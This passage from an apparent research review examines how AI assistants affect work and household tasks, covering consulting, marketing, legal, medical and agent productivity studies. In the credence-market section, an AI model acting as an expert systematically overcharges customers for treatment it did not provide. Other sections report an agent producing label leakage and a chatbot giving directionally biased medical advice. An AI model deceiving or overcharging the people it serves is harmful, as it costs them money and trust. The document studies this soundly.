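Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that seem equally difficult to a person can lie on opposite sides of it. The training did not protect people from the mistake, although the difference between the two AI groups may be due to chance. The brand task was only one task, and the researchers chose it because GPT-4 had failed it in advance tests. The loss of accuracy therefore shows what can happen when consultants use AI for a task beyond the frontier, but it does not measure how often they would do so.

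That frontier reflects what the April 2023 version of GPT-4 could do, and it has moved a long way since. Current models are much better at combining a spreadsheet with interview notes, so the 2023 scores are not a good reason to avoid such tasks. The finding about how people and graders responded to a wrong answer may still hold with newer models.

The people who graded the recommendations for coherence and persuasiveness did not know which brand was correct. Wrong recommendations written without AI averaged 5.3, and those written with GPT-4 scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher. On average, the wrong answers written with GPT-4 therefore scored higher than the correct ones consultants wrote without AI, which averaged 6.0. Newer models write even more fluently, so the quality of the prose has become a worse guide to the quality of the analysis.

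The unevenness may last too, as long as models fail at some tasks and their failures look like their successes. The school governor can't tell from a draft recommendation alone whether the assistant took account of a footnote about next year's pension costs. The governor has to search the papers for facts that would change the recommendation and check whether the draft deals with them.

### Writing like another department

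Tasks also differ in how much an outsider has to know to finish them. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) asked 78 employees of IG, a British financial technology company, to plan and then write an article for its website. Some wrote such articles for a living, others were marketing specialists from the same department who had never written one, and the rest were software developers and data scientists. The researchers randomly chose some people in each group to use the company's own AI tools.

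IG executives rated the work from 1 to 5. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) reports the averages:

| | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web writers | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Developers and data scientists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

With AI, all three groups produced outlines of about the same quality, and these were better than the outlines the writers produced without it. On the full article, the marketing specialists did about as well as the writers, but the developers and data scientists did not. AI did not improve their articles, which scored 3.42 without it. Vendraminelli and colleagues call this limit the "GenAI wall". The study split 78 people into six groups of about 13, so differences of a tenth of a point are not meaningful, but the half-point gap in the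 last column is harder to dismiss.

In *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (2026), Candelon and Bojinov attribute the gap to how people edited the drafts. (Bojinov worked on the experiment.) The developers and data scientists edited them as if they were technical documentation. They shortened articles that needed a certain length to rank well in search engines, and deleted the lines that invited readers to act. One data scientist did not understand the catchy openings the tool suggested and "added random stuff" to make the article sound more like marketing.

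However, Harvard Business Review reports that many of them simply copied and pasted the tool's output. If the edits made good drafts worse, the outsiders should have left them alone. If the drafts were mediocre and the outsiders failed to improve them, someone who knows the work needs to review the text before it goes out. If the executives had rated some unedited drafts, the results would have shown which problem occurred.

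Some of the missing knowledge would fit into a brief. A web writer could write down for a developer how long an article should be and what it should ask the reader to do, and include two good examples. The developer could then pass the brief to the assistant. Tone is harder to write down, and a developer who considers marketing language a fault may still remove it. Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to move as models improve.

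### A business problem with all the facts supplied

Large gains are possible when a task doesn't depend on the customs of one profession. Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025. Each received a fictional email from a boss about a business problem, and several sources of information. They had to write a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. Half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Participants earned up to about $18 in gift cards, with more for better answers.

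The researchers compared people who had only finished high school or had completed less than half of a degree with people who had more education. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher. With AI, the gap was 0.139, about a quarter as large. Scores improved with AI by 1.242 standard deviations in the less educated group and 0.834 in the more educated group, so less educated people with AI scored about 0.69 standard deviations higher than more educated people without it.

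The remaining gap seems to come partly from how people used the assistant. It helped both groups a lot, but the chat records show that the more educated participants wrote more detailed requests and organised the work somewhat better.

Immediately afterwards, everyone had to explain the root cause of the problem and recall facts about the case without AI. Those who had used the assistant did no worse than the others, and the less educated among them did slightly better, by 0.171 standard deviations. People in the BCG experiment learned nothing measurable, but Wiles and colleagues tested them on general technical knowledge, while Cruces and colleagues asked about the case participants had just worked on. An assistant may therefore help someone understand a particular problem without teaching them the wider field.

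People who relied heavily on the assistant wrote good replies even if they put in little effort, but they could explain the problem well afterwards only if they had also worked at it. Participants chose how hard to work, so the difference in how well they explained it may partly reflect existing differences between them. The finding still matters to anyone who will have to defend a recommendation in a meeting, because a reader can't tell from the written reply whether its sender understands it.

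### An open-ended analysis with an agent

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 employees of a large technology company (designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists) do a much less defined task. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. All of them used the same coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and talked through what they were doing.

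Participants were told in the instructions that the data did not record who had left, and they had to find a sensible way around this. When the researchers gave the agent the whole task at once, it made up the missing information from other columns and then used those same columns to predict it, which data scientists call label leakage.

The treasurer could run into the same problem. Suppose the club's list shows how often each member attended but not who cancelled. An assistant might mark everyone who came fewer than three times as "likely to cancel", build a model that predicts this label from attendance, and report that it is 95% accurate. That figure only measures how well the model reproduces the rule the assistant made up, so it is not evidence about who cancels.

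Fifteen of the 20 participants built a working model, and 11 of those models had this flaw. None of the 11 people noticed it. Four of them were among the eight participants the researchers classed as data science experts, based on self-reported experience.

The 12 novices' work was about 15 percentage points more complete than the experts' work, but the novices understood it less. In interviews, experts scored an average of 51% on questions about the model they had just built, and novices scored 22%. Two novice designers handed in everything the task required but scored zero on those questions. Three of the eight experts also scored zero, after leaving most of the work to the agent.

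The people who understood their work best had explored the data themselves, divided up the problem and questioned what the agent did. But their work was 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for those who understood little. The time limit probably widened this gap, because the task came from a hiring test that allowed several days.

Two participants asked AI to check their work, one by having agents criticise each other and the other by asking whether the result met every requirement. Both finished the whole task, but neither discovered the leakage, which can make a result meaningless even if it meets every listed requirement. Participants who had expressed more trust in AI beforehand felt more confident about their results, but graders did not rate those results higher.

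Ma and colleagues present these patterns as ideas for larger studies to test, which is appropriate because they studied only 20 people from one company. The leakage is still a useful warning. The model was about three years newer than the one in the brand experiment, yet people again accepted a polished answer that contained a basic error.

### Skill in using the assistant

The important skill may be using an assistant well, rather than knowing the subject. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students, mostly in engineering, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. They randomly assigned the students to study either with only the free version of ChatGPT or with anything except AI, such as textbooks and videos. In the final exam, the ChatGPT group scored 56% and the other group 48%.

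The students who gained most from ChatGPT were good at asking precise questions, checking the answers and refining the request, which Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence. Beginners with this skill benefited much more than beginners without it. Students with better grades or more knowledge of the subject at the start did not gain significantly more than others.

The study has several weaknesses. It compares only the people who stayed, and twenty dropped out of the group without AI but only nine out of the ChatGPT group. The paper describes its measure of competence as a self-assessment in one place and as inferred from behaviour in another. Finally, an exam tests what people learned, not whether they can produce a usable analysis.

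Some of the beginners with ChatGPT also received a list of the essential topics and the order in which to study them. They scored 45%, compared with 38% for beginners without the list, and their scores varied less. The list helped most for beginners with little skill in using AI. This evidence is weak because the difference could be due to chance, but another group that had to study for an extra hour a day didn't improve. Someone who doesn't know what to ask may get more from a specialist's list of questions than from a longer conversation with the assistant.

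### When the gap closes

Researchers disagree about whether assistants make workers' performance more alike or mainly reward those who already know how to frame and judge the work. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025) argues that this depends on the complexity of the task, and that AI helps weaker performers most on well-defined work. But assistants closed at least three-quarters of the gap on both the coding task at BCG, which had ten steps, and the business problem in Argentina, which combined several sources.

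*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers a better explanation. In the studies where differences between weaker and stronger users shrank, the AI either supplied expertise that weaker users lacked or produced reliably good work. For example, a customer service assistant trained on successful agents' conversations helped novices most. Differences grew, or people did worse, when users had to decide for themselves what to accept. When small business owners in Kenya received open-ended advice from an AI, those whose businesses were already doing well gained, while those with weaker businesses lost.

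A simple equation shows why this would happen:

quality of the result = quality of the draft + effect of the person's changes.

Without an assistant, differences in skill affect the whole result. If the assistant gives everyone the same good draft and it needs little change, the results will be nearly the same, as with the outlines at IG. If the draft needs correcting, the results will depend on how much each person's corrections improve it, and an outsider's changes can make it worse. Drafts also vary, because some people explain the task better than others, which may account for some of the gap that remained in Argentina.

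| Feature of the task | The gap tends to close | The gap tends to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the problem | Somebody already has, as with the rules for cleaning the sales files | The person must, as in predicting football matches or which employees will leave |
| Where the necessary facts are | In the material supplied, as in the boss's email | Partly missing, or known only to people in the field |
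| Who can recognise a good result | Most people, as with an outline | Mainly insiders, as with a finished marketing article |

The evidence that assistants close gaps in performance is stronger, because it includes large randomised trials. The evidence that expertise still matters comes mostly from smaller groups, and some of it only compares people who chose to work in different ways. But the trials mainly cover tasks defined in advance, and a closed gap doesn't mean the work is good enough. On the brand recommendation, an assistant could have made consultants' answers more alike by leading them all to the same wrong one.

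Better models will produce better drafts, and agents that do the whole task will leave people less to correct, but neither will help the treasurer judge whether "likely to cancel" is the right thing to predict. If the club has a member who works with data, fifteen minutes with that person is probably more useful before the analysis than after it. The treasurer and that member could agree on what counts as cancelling and which facts the club knew beforehand, and the assistant could then do the calculations.

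The treasurer can also test a prediction without understanding how the model works. Suppose 40 of the 900 members cancelled last year. The treasurer gives the assistant only what the club knew before that year began and asks for the 40 members most likely to leave. Picking names at random would find about two of the people who left. If the assistant's list contains 15 of them, the model has found something useful, but if it contains only three, the treasurer should ignore the model, however convincing the report. A club that never recorded who cancelled can't run this test and should start keeping that record before it asks for predictions.

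## Household tasks and questions usually put to a professional

People who compare boilers, plan a trip or help a child with algebra usually work alone, and nobody records how long the task took or how well it turned out. That makes such unpaid work, known as home production, harder to study than office work, although AI assistants are at least as common at home. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 34% of Americans had used generative AI outside work, while 26% of those with jobs had used it at work.

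### Browsing records from 200,000 homes

Blank and colleagues studied the browsing records of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. The households had let Comscore, which measures website audiences, install tracking software on their home computers in return for free programs and similar rewards. By the end of 2024, 16% of the households had used ChatGPT on these computers. The share was 24% among the youngest households and 11% among the oldest, and the gap was growing.

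Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because someone who loses a job may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites. The researchers tried to get around this in five steps:

1. A language model sorted 160,000 websites by purpose. Google, Amazon and online course platforms counted as productive, Facebook as leisure and YouTube as mixed.
2. It also judged how many of each site's five main activities ChatGPT could help with. Wikipedia scored five and Netflix zero.
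3. For each household, the researchers worked out how much of its browsing time in 2021 went to sites that scored four or five. They call this the household's exposure.
4. Among households of similar age and income in the same area, they measured how much more often the exposed ones later took up ChatGPT.
5. They measured how much more the browsing of exposed households changed between 2022 and 2024, and divided that by the difference in take-up.

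Exposure serves here as an instrument, something that affects the outcome only by influencing who uses the tool. Households whose exposure was one unit higher on a logarithmic scale were 1.9 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT, and their leisure browsing grew by 2.9 log points more. A log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm, which is close to a 1% change when the total change is small but not when it is large. Dividing 2.9 by 0.019 gives an estimated effect of ChatGPT use of about 150 log points, which means leisure browsing grew by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5. Productive browsing rose by only 1 log point, so the researchers describe it as unchanged.

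In the half hours when people opened ChatGPT, they spent 80% of their other browsing time on productive sites and 8% on leisure sites. Google, course platforms, the design tool Canva and the job site Indeed were unusually common. People therefore seem to have used ChatGPT mostly for schoolwork, job applications and chores, not to find entertainment.

### How browsing time becomes an efficiency gain

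The records show how long people spent on websites but not what they got done there, so Blank and colleagues inferred the efficiency gain from a model of how households divide their time.

When people spend more time at the computer, they normally do more of everything, but leisure grows fastest. The evidence for this comes from rainfall, which keeps people indoors. When rain raised total browsing by 10%, productive browsing rose by about 9% and leisure browsing by about 14%. By that pattern, a rise of 151 log points in leisure browsing should come with a rise of about 102 in productive browsing, but productive browsing rose by only 1. In the model, the missing 101 log points are the effect of ChatGPT, which let people do the same tasks in less time. This equals a factor of about 2.76, or an efficiency gain of 176%. If ChatGPT also made leisure somewhat more efficient, the gain falls to 76%,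 which gives the published range of 76% to 176%.

These percentages are easy to misread, because they are not the ordinary increase in how much a person gets done per hour. What the model calculates is

(1 − η) × ln(1 + δ) = 0.678 × 1.512 − 0.011 = 1.014.

Here δ is the increase in efficiency, and η describes how people respond when a task gets faster. If η is 0, they do the same amount as before and keep all the time they save. If η is 1, they do so much more that they save no time. The published range of 76% to 176% is for the whole left side, which the researchers call the scaled gain. Under their middle assumption, η is about 0.84, and solving for δ implies that productive tasks become between 32 and more than 500 times as efficient. An hour spent comparing insurance policies would shrink to between seven seconds and two minutes. A single task might speed up that much, but an average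 over all shopping, schoolwork and job hunting could not, so the paper should not have compared the scaled gain with the time savings from workplace experiments. Under other assumptions that Blank and colleagues tried, the scaled gain falls to about 30%, or to between 1% and 2%.

The estimates behind the model are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for leisure browsing runs from an 11% increase to an eighteenfold increase. The interval for productive browsing includes both a fall of more than half and a rise to more than double, so the estimate doesn't establish that productive browsing was unchanged.

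The increase in total browsing is another difficulty. If ChatGPT saves someone an hour of research and they spend it on a game, their total time at the computer stays the same. But in the estimates, total browsing rose to about 3.5 times its earlier level and productive browsing did not fall, so the extra leisure browsing must have replaced something else, such as television, phone use or sleep.

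The instrument may be flawed because many of the sites with high scores are for school and college, and a teenager who used them in 2021 and left school in 2023 would probably have more time for games with or without ChatGPT. Blank and colleagues found no difference in trends during the year before ChatGPT came out, which is reassuring, but that check wouldn't detect a change that began later. The method also magnifies small errors because it divides by a small difference in take-up. If something else raised leisure browsing by 1% for each unit of exposure, it would add about 53 log points to the result.

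The data also leave out phones. A parent who stops searching on the family computer and asks the ChatGPT app instead appears more efficient in the data, even if the task takes just as long. The records end in 2024, so they offer little information about current assistants, which can search many sites on their own. Someone who stops searching after getting a wrong answer appears the same in the records as someone who found the right one sooner. The study is good evidence that households use ChatGPT for practical tasks, but much weaker evidence of how much time it saves them.

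### Hiring someone, doing it alone or giving up

People with a medical, legal or financial question can use an AI assistant to prepare for seeing a professional, to replace the professional, or to get advice they would otherwise have gone without. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) models how a person with a legal claim chooses among hiring a lawyer, going to court alone and dropping the matter.

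Suppose a tenant wants a deposit back. A lawyer charges $2,000 and wins 80% of such cases. Without one, the tenant wins 40% of the time, and preparing the documents takes effort the tenant values at $800. If the claim is worth v, the expected gains are

- 0.8v − 2,000 with a lawyer,
- 0.4v − 800 alone,
- 0 for dropping it.

An assistant that halves the effort of drafting reduces the $800 to $400. The best choice then changes for two groups of claims:

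| Value of the claim | Best choice without an assistant | Best choice with one |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | Drop it | Drop it |
| $1,000 to $2,000 | Drop it | Go to court alone |
| $2,000 to $3,000 | Go to court alone | Go to court alone |
| $3,000 to $4,000 | Hire a lawyer | Go to court alone |
| Over $4,000 | Hire a lawyer | Hire a lawyer |

A tenant with a $1,500 claim and one with a $3,500 claim each gain $200 on average from the assistant. In the model, though, people know their chances. If a convincing draft hides that their real chance of winning without a lawyer is 25%, the tenant with the smaller claim loses only $25 on average compared with dropping it. The tenant with the larger claim loses $325 compared with hiring the lawyer, because overconfidence costs people more when they had a good alternative.

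### Preparing for a doctor's appointment

At one public hospital in Sichuan, China, a visit lasts about nine minutes. In June 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, offered a chatbot to a randomly chosen half of the patients who booked online with 117 of the hospital's doctors. They received the link right after booking, on average a day before the visit. The chatbot asked about their symptoms, discussed their concerns and reminded them that the doctor's recommendations came first.

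The comparison covered 11,666 visits, but only 17% of the people offered the link used it. The main results are therefore intention-to-treat effects, which measure the average effect of being offered the tool, including on people who never used it. Dividing these effects by 17% estimates the average effect on people who did use it, assuming the offer had no effect on the rest.

| | Average across visits | Effect of the offer | Estimated effect on users |
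|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor prescribed a medicine | 87% | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Doctor ordered a test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16 points |

Prescriptions for antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine both fell. Patients spent slightly less on medicines and perhaps more on tests, with no clear change in total spending. They were a little less likely to return within two weeks, though this could be chance, and people may stay away for reasons other than feeling better.

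The conversations help explain the pattern. Patients brought up medicines in 11% of their messages, but the chatbot discussed them in 59% of its replies. It usually added warnings, including 88% of the time for antibiotics. But it recommended tests without reservation in 95% of the replies that mentioned them. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to legal risk, because a developer could be blamed for a harmful drug, while the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test. A chatbot that can't examine anyone also has a medical reason to be slower to suggest a drug than a test. When the researchers sent the same messages to six well-known models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of them favoured tests. But the share of unreserved recommendations for medicines ranged from 10% to 56%, which suggests that developers' choices matter too.

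It is hard to say whether patients were better off, because the researchers could not tell how many of the missing prescriptions patients needed or how many of the extra tests found anything. Fewer prescriptions may be an improvement, since doctors in China are known to overprescribe antibiotics. The effects occurred mainly among doctors who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere. Patients without the chatbot who saw the same doctors received the same care as before.

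Doctors who had seen patients with the chatbot gave somewhat better reports of their patients in general. For example, 25% said that patients described their symptoms very clearly, compared with 19% of the other doctors. More of them also found conversations smooth, but fewer expected patients to follow their advice. These differences are uncertain because only 171 doctors answered, and fewer than one in ten of the visits in the study had involved the chatbot, so it had little chance to change a doctor's general impression.

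Among patients offered the chatbot, however, 83% were very satisfied with the visit, compared with about 86% of the others, a difference that could be chance. They also found communication less smooth, and 84.5% intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% of the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that doctors may have been less polite to patients who seemed knowledgeable, as earlier research in China found. Patients may also have arrived with more questions than nine minutes allowed, after a chatbot had answered them for as long as they liked. The conversations suggest a third explanation, that patients who had just read several warnings about antibiotics may have hesitated when prescribed one.

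Patients offered the chatbot gave different survey answers, but they bought their medicines and completed their tests as often as other patients. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and the response rate was lower among those offered the chatbot, so some of the gap in answers may come from who replied. A drop of more than five points is also large for a tool that five in six people ignored.

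Preparing with an assistant can change what happens in the appointment, and this is its best-supported benefit. Whether the change helps depends partly on the advice the patient brings. The patient from the first section could ask for a one-page summary of symptoms, dates and current medicines, plus the three most important questions. They should also ask the assistant for reasons against having a test and reasons for taking a medicine, since it may leave these out. A good, quick question for the doctor is "How would the result change the treatment?"

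### Going to court without a lawyer

The clearest sign that people now act without a professional comes from American federal courts. Zhang and colleagues found that for nearly two decades, someone represented themselves in between 9.5% and 12.1% of civil cases not brought by prisoners. In the 2025 fiscal year, the share was 16.8%. They compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts because prisoners have much less access to chatbots. Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more in the non-prisoner cases, or 5.7 after adjusting for an earlier trend. The increase was especially large in several kinds of case that require a lot of writing. The comparison is imperfect because most prisoners already filed without a lawyer, so their share had little room to grow.

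Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million federal filings and found a similar rise among plaintiffs, the people who bring a case. The numbers also help separate people who replaced a lawyer from people who would not have sued:

| Average filings per quarter | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs without a lawyer | 4,152 | 6,423 |
| Plaintiffs with a lawyer | 31,654 | 30,637 |

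Filings without a lawyer rose by 2,271, while those with one fell by 1,017. Even if all 1,017 had instead been filed without a lawyer, they would explain less than half of the increase. The true share is probably smaller, because both kinds of filing rose in civil rights cases, and in another large category the decline in cases with lawyers began before ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues also report that household spending on legal services stayed above its pre-pandemic trend. So far there is little sign of the fall in paid advice that Cunningham's theory predicts if home production replaces it on a large scale.

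Most of the new plaintiffs therefore seem to be people who would otherwise not have sued. To see how they fared, Cohen-Sasson analysed 12,842 complaints, the documents that open a case, from plaintiffs without lawyers. A program flagged complaints with unusually even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and many words typical of AI writing. It flagged some complaints from before ChatGPT existed. Among complaints that did not use a court's standard form, the flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release.

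The flagged complaints looked more professional, with about 6 legal citations per thousand words compared with 4.4 in the others. Their plaintiffs were more often filing for the first time. But courts dismissed 61% of the flagged complaints, compared with 54% of the rest, and the flagged cases were more likely to end before the defendant had answered. Plaintiffs rarely won in either group, and the difference in wins was too small to distinguish from chance.

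That doesn't prove that AI made the complaints worse. People whose case no lawyer would take may be the most likely to turn to a chatbot, and their cases would probably fail however the complaint was written. Timing could also exaggerate the gap. The share of flagged complaints grew from 2023 to 2025, so flagged cases are newer on average, and Cohen-Sasson could count only cases that had ended. Recent cases that have already ended are mostly ones that a court threw out quickly. The flag also misses some complaints written with AI and marks some written without it.

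The results do not support the idea that better-written complaints win more often. But for someone who would not have sued otherwise, even a small chance of winning may be worth taking, and being heard can matter in itself. If the win rate stays the same, more filings also mean more wins, though they make more work for the courts and the people being sued. Among plaintiffs without lawyers, the share who received a fee waiver fell from 42% to 36%, so those who benefit may not be the people with the least money.

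Using an AI assistant in place of a lawyer on a complex matter is still risky. Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2026 test by the firm Vals AI in which the best model fully passed only about a quarter of a set of demanding legal tasks. All three researchers work for micro1, a company that publishes legal tests for AI, though not this one. A more promising use is finding out early whether a case is worth bringing. The tenant can ask the assistant why a court might dismiss the claim, which deadline applies and whether this is the right court, and then check the deadline and the choice of court on the court's website. If enough money is at stake, the tenant can spend an hour with a lawyer on those points, which costs much less than having the lawyer run the case.

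### Who the advice is for

A lawyer, doctor or mechanic often knows what a customer needs and whether the customer received it, but the customer may never find out. Economists call such services credence goods. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, built a small market of this kind to see what happens when an AI replaces the expert.

Each market had four experts and four customers. Each customer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem and did not know which it was. Having it solved was worth 10 points. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 points and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both kinds. Experts first announced a price for each treatment. Customers then chose an expert or stayed away and kept 1.6 points. The expert could see which problem the customer had, and under the loosest rules could provide the cheap treatment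 and charge for the expensive one. Under a liability rule, the expert had to solve the problem but could still overcharge.

About 300 people played experts and about 300 played customers. In another version, new customers faced experts run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, which were told to earn as much as possible. The table shows the results for AI experts that had no information about the game beyond its rules.

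| | Human experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| **No rules:** customers who chose an expert | 66% | 44% |
| Total earned by four customers | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| Total earned by four experts | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| **Liability:** customers who chose an expert | 78% | 78% |
| Total earned by four customers | 10.1 | 7.6 |
| Total earned by four experts | 5.2 | 12.4 |

Without rules, customers in the AI market earned less than the 6.4 points that four customers would have earned together by all staying away, so those who distrusted the AI were right. The AI always gave the cheap treatment and charged the high price. Most human experts were honest even though they could have earned more by cheating and nobody could punish them, although about 30% meant to cheat at least one customer. Liability brought customers back to the AI experts, but the experts kept most of the gain by charging high prices.

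When Erlei ran markets made up entirely of AIs, the model cheated customers even when it had no stated goal, so the instruction to earn as much as possible doesn't explain the cheating by itself. Under the loosest rules, the model was mostly honest only when told to care about fairness or total earnings. In another experiment, human experts could hand their decisions to the AI and choose its goal, and many chose to maximise what both sides earned together. These markets did better than markets with only human experts, but only when customers could see the AI's goal.

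This experiment applies more to a chatbot that a clinic, bank or repair company offers its customers than to a general assistant, whose provider doesn't earn a fee from the operation the assistant recommends. But the hospital study shows that advice can be biased even when the chatbot isn't selling anything, and users can't see why.

Erlei cites consumer surveys in which between 62% and 74% of younger American adults used generative AI to manage their finances. Those figures don't show whether anyone chose a better pension as a result. Some financial answers are easy to check, such as whether a tax deduction exists, because the tax authority publishes the rule. Others, such as which fund to buy, may take twenty years to prove wrong, and even then the person can't tell whether the advice was bad or they were unlucky.

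An insurer's chatbot has the policy documents, but the insurer profits if the customer buys more expensive cover. The provider of a general assistant has no stake in the sale, but the assistant may have an outdated version of the policy. A customer worried about slow leaks in a house with old pipes can use the insurer's chatbot to find the relevant clause and a general assistant to ask whether the extra cover is worth its price. Before paying, they should ask the insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers slow leaks, so that someone is accountable if the advice is wrong.

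## Handing a whole piece of work to an agent

People pay professionals to do tasks above a certain size. A sports club that wants a tournament poster, a promotional video or a floor plan for a new clubhouse usually hires someone, because no member can make one that looks right. Agents now attempt such jobs from start to finish. Whether this helps depends on how much time the agent saves the person and how often a paying customer would accept its work.

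### The same request to a search assistant and an agent

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, the Harvard and Perplexity paper behind the earlier comparison of conversations and agents, also has data from February to May 2026 on two Perplexity products. Perplexity Search answers questions with citations. Perplexity Computer is an agent that browses, runs code, creates files and operates other programs until it has a finished result.

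People tend to give an agent larger jobs, so a simple comparison of the two products would mostly compare different tasks. The researchers therefore looked for people who had sent nearly the same opening request to both. They kept only cases in which the agent did more than research, such as running code or creating a file. Their sample contains 10,000 pairs of requests from 8,357 people.

| | Search | Computer |
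|---|---|---|
| Average time the machine worked per session | 33 seconds | 26 minutes |
| Median time the machine worked per session | 14 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Messages from the user per session | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Sessions in which the program paused to ask the user something | 0.8% | 38% |
| Sessions in which the user stopped the program | 3.4% | 3.7% |

Half of the agent's sessions needed less than nine minutes of machine time, but some ran for more than an hour and raised the average. The agent also needed the user more often than one might expect of an "autonomous" agent. It paused mostly to ask for approval or to clarify the request. Someone who leaves a job running overnight may find in the morning that the agent stopped after two minutes to ask a question.

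The researchers conclude that users of the agent spend more of their follow-up messages on checking and extending the work than users of Search do, but the difference is small. In 1,000 pairs with longer conversations, requests to verify something made up 10.5% of follow-up messages to the agent and 9.7% of those to Search. Requests to add something made up 14.2% for the agent and 12.5% for Search.

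### How the researchers arrived at 269 minutes

According to the paper, the average task would take a person 269 minutes with Search and 36 minutes with the agent, which is 87% less time. It would also cost 94% less with the agent. These figures are estimates made without timing people doing the tasks.

For Search, the researchers listed everything the agent did in each matched session, estimated how long a skilled person would need for each action, and added up the times.

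| Action by the agent | Minutes assigned to a person |
|---|---|
| Create a file | 15 |
| Write and run a piece of code | 15 |
| Edit a file | 10 |
| Complete a job of several steps in a browser | 10 |
| Run a command | 5 |
| Exchange data with another program | 5 |
| Find a file | 3 |
| Export a file | 2 |
| Search the web, open a page or read a document | 0 |

The researchers counted research time as zero because Search already does the research. For the agent, they added its 26 minutes of work to an assumed 10 minutes for the person to write the request and review the result. Someone who does other things while the agent works spends only those 10 minutes, so the estimated saving in human time is 96%.

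The cost estimate multiplies human time by an average hourly wage for the subject, from $25 for travel to $67 for law, and adds the cost of running the model, which was $4 to $10 per task for the agent. The wages make little difference to the result, which depends almost entirely on the assumed minutes of human time. At $30 an hour for every subject, the cost would still fall by about 90%.

Adding up the agent's actions counts the work of fixing its mistakes as savings. Suppose the treasurer asks for a clean membership list. The agent creates a file with a small program in it, runs the program and exports the list, which count as 15, 5 and 2 minutes of human work, or 22 in total. If the program has an error, the agent also has to edit the file and run it again, which raises the total to 37. The error adds 15 minutes to the estimated saving, although the treasurer gets the same list.

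Other assumptions make the saving look too small. The estimate doesn't include the time a person would need to read Search's answers and plan the work.

The figure of 10 minutes for oversight looks too low. With 5.3 messages per session, it leaves less than two minutes to write each message and read the response. The clinical trial coordinators in the earlier experiment needed a median of 90 minutes to check and correct a spreadsheet that AI had filled in.

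### How well the estimate holds up

In one of three checks on their result, the researchers gave a language model only the text of each request and asked how long a skilled professional with Search would need. Its estimates averaged 227 minutes, close to the 269 minutes from the list of actions. This check avoids counting the agent's mistakes, but both estimates assume that the person would carry out every step by hand, so they could be wrong for the same reason.

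The researchers also interviewed 25 people who used the agent. Those who could give figures said it made their work between 5 and 300 times as fast, with a median of about 25. One task, a synthesis of 1,000 pages, went from about two weeks to 15 minutes, which is too short to include a full check. The researchers recruited only active users, for whom the agent probably works best, and they describe the interviews as supporting evidence.

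Finally, they tested how wrong their assumptions could be before the agent lost its advantage. It remained faster on average even if their estimates of how long people would take were up to seven times too high, or if oversight took up to four hours, 24 times as long as they had assumed.

That is reassuring, but they changed only one assumption at a time. Suppose the assigned minutes are four times too high and oversight takes 40 minutes. The average task then takes 67 minutes with Search and 66 with the agent, so people finish at about the same time. They still save 27 minutes of their own time if every result is usable. If only 60% are usable and they have to do the rest by hand, that saving disappears too, because the agent spares them an average of about 40 minutes of work per task (0.6 × 67), the same time they spend on oversight.

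A person might also do the task in a much quicker way than the agent. A shopper who wants to compare five vacuum cleaners might write three numbers on an envelope, while the agent builds a formatted spreadsheet. Counting the time the shopper would need to create and edit that spreadsheet exaggerates the saving. Even without correcting for this, shopping requests had the smallest estimated time saving of any subject, at 79%.

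Many people would never have done the task by hand, so the agent saves them no time, as with the physiotherapist's thirty papers. The estimate still counts the full time for these tasks as saved.

The researchers compared quality by looking at what users wrote next. Users showed clear dissatisfaction, such as by correcting the response or repeating the request, after 1.3% of the agent's responses and 2.9% of Search's. This measure covers only sessions in which the user wrote more than once, so it misses people who gave up after one bad result. It also misses errors that users didn't notice, and the consulting experiments described earlier show that readers can be pleased with a polished wrong answer. People who sent the same request twice may have done so because Search had already given them a poor result, which would make Search look worse than it usually is.

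Some of the researchers work for Perplexity, which benefits if customers believe the agent saves hours. But the paper publishes its list of assigned minutes, so readers can redo the calculation with different values. Its data are good evidence that people hand over long jobs and usually let them finish, but the 87% figure is much weaker evidence of how much time they save.

### Work outside the user's own field

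The paper also reports that people use the agent for a wider range of work than Search. Among 8,000 people in eight occupational groups, 59% of requests to the agent fell outside the person's main field, compared with 50% of requests to Search. The gap was 19 percentage points for people in management and 1 point for people in finance.

The method probably exaggerates this gap. The researchers did not know people's occupations, so they inferred each person's occupation from the most common subject of their Search requests. For example, someone might be equally interested in health and finance and use both products in the same way. If six of their ten Search requests happen to concern health, the method classifies them as a health worker, and 40% of their Search requests fall outside that field. If five of their ten agent requests concern finance, 50% of their agent requests fall outside it.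 This 10-point gap comes entirely from chance. The bias is smaller for people who made many requests.

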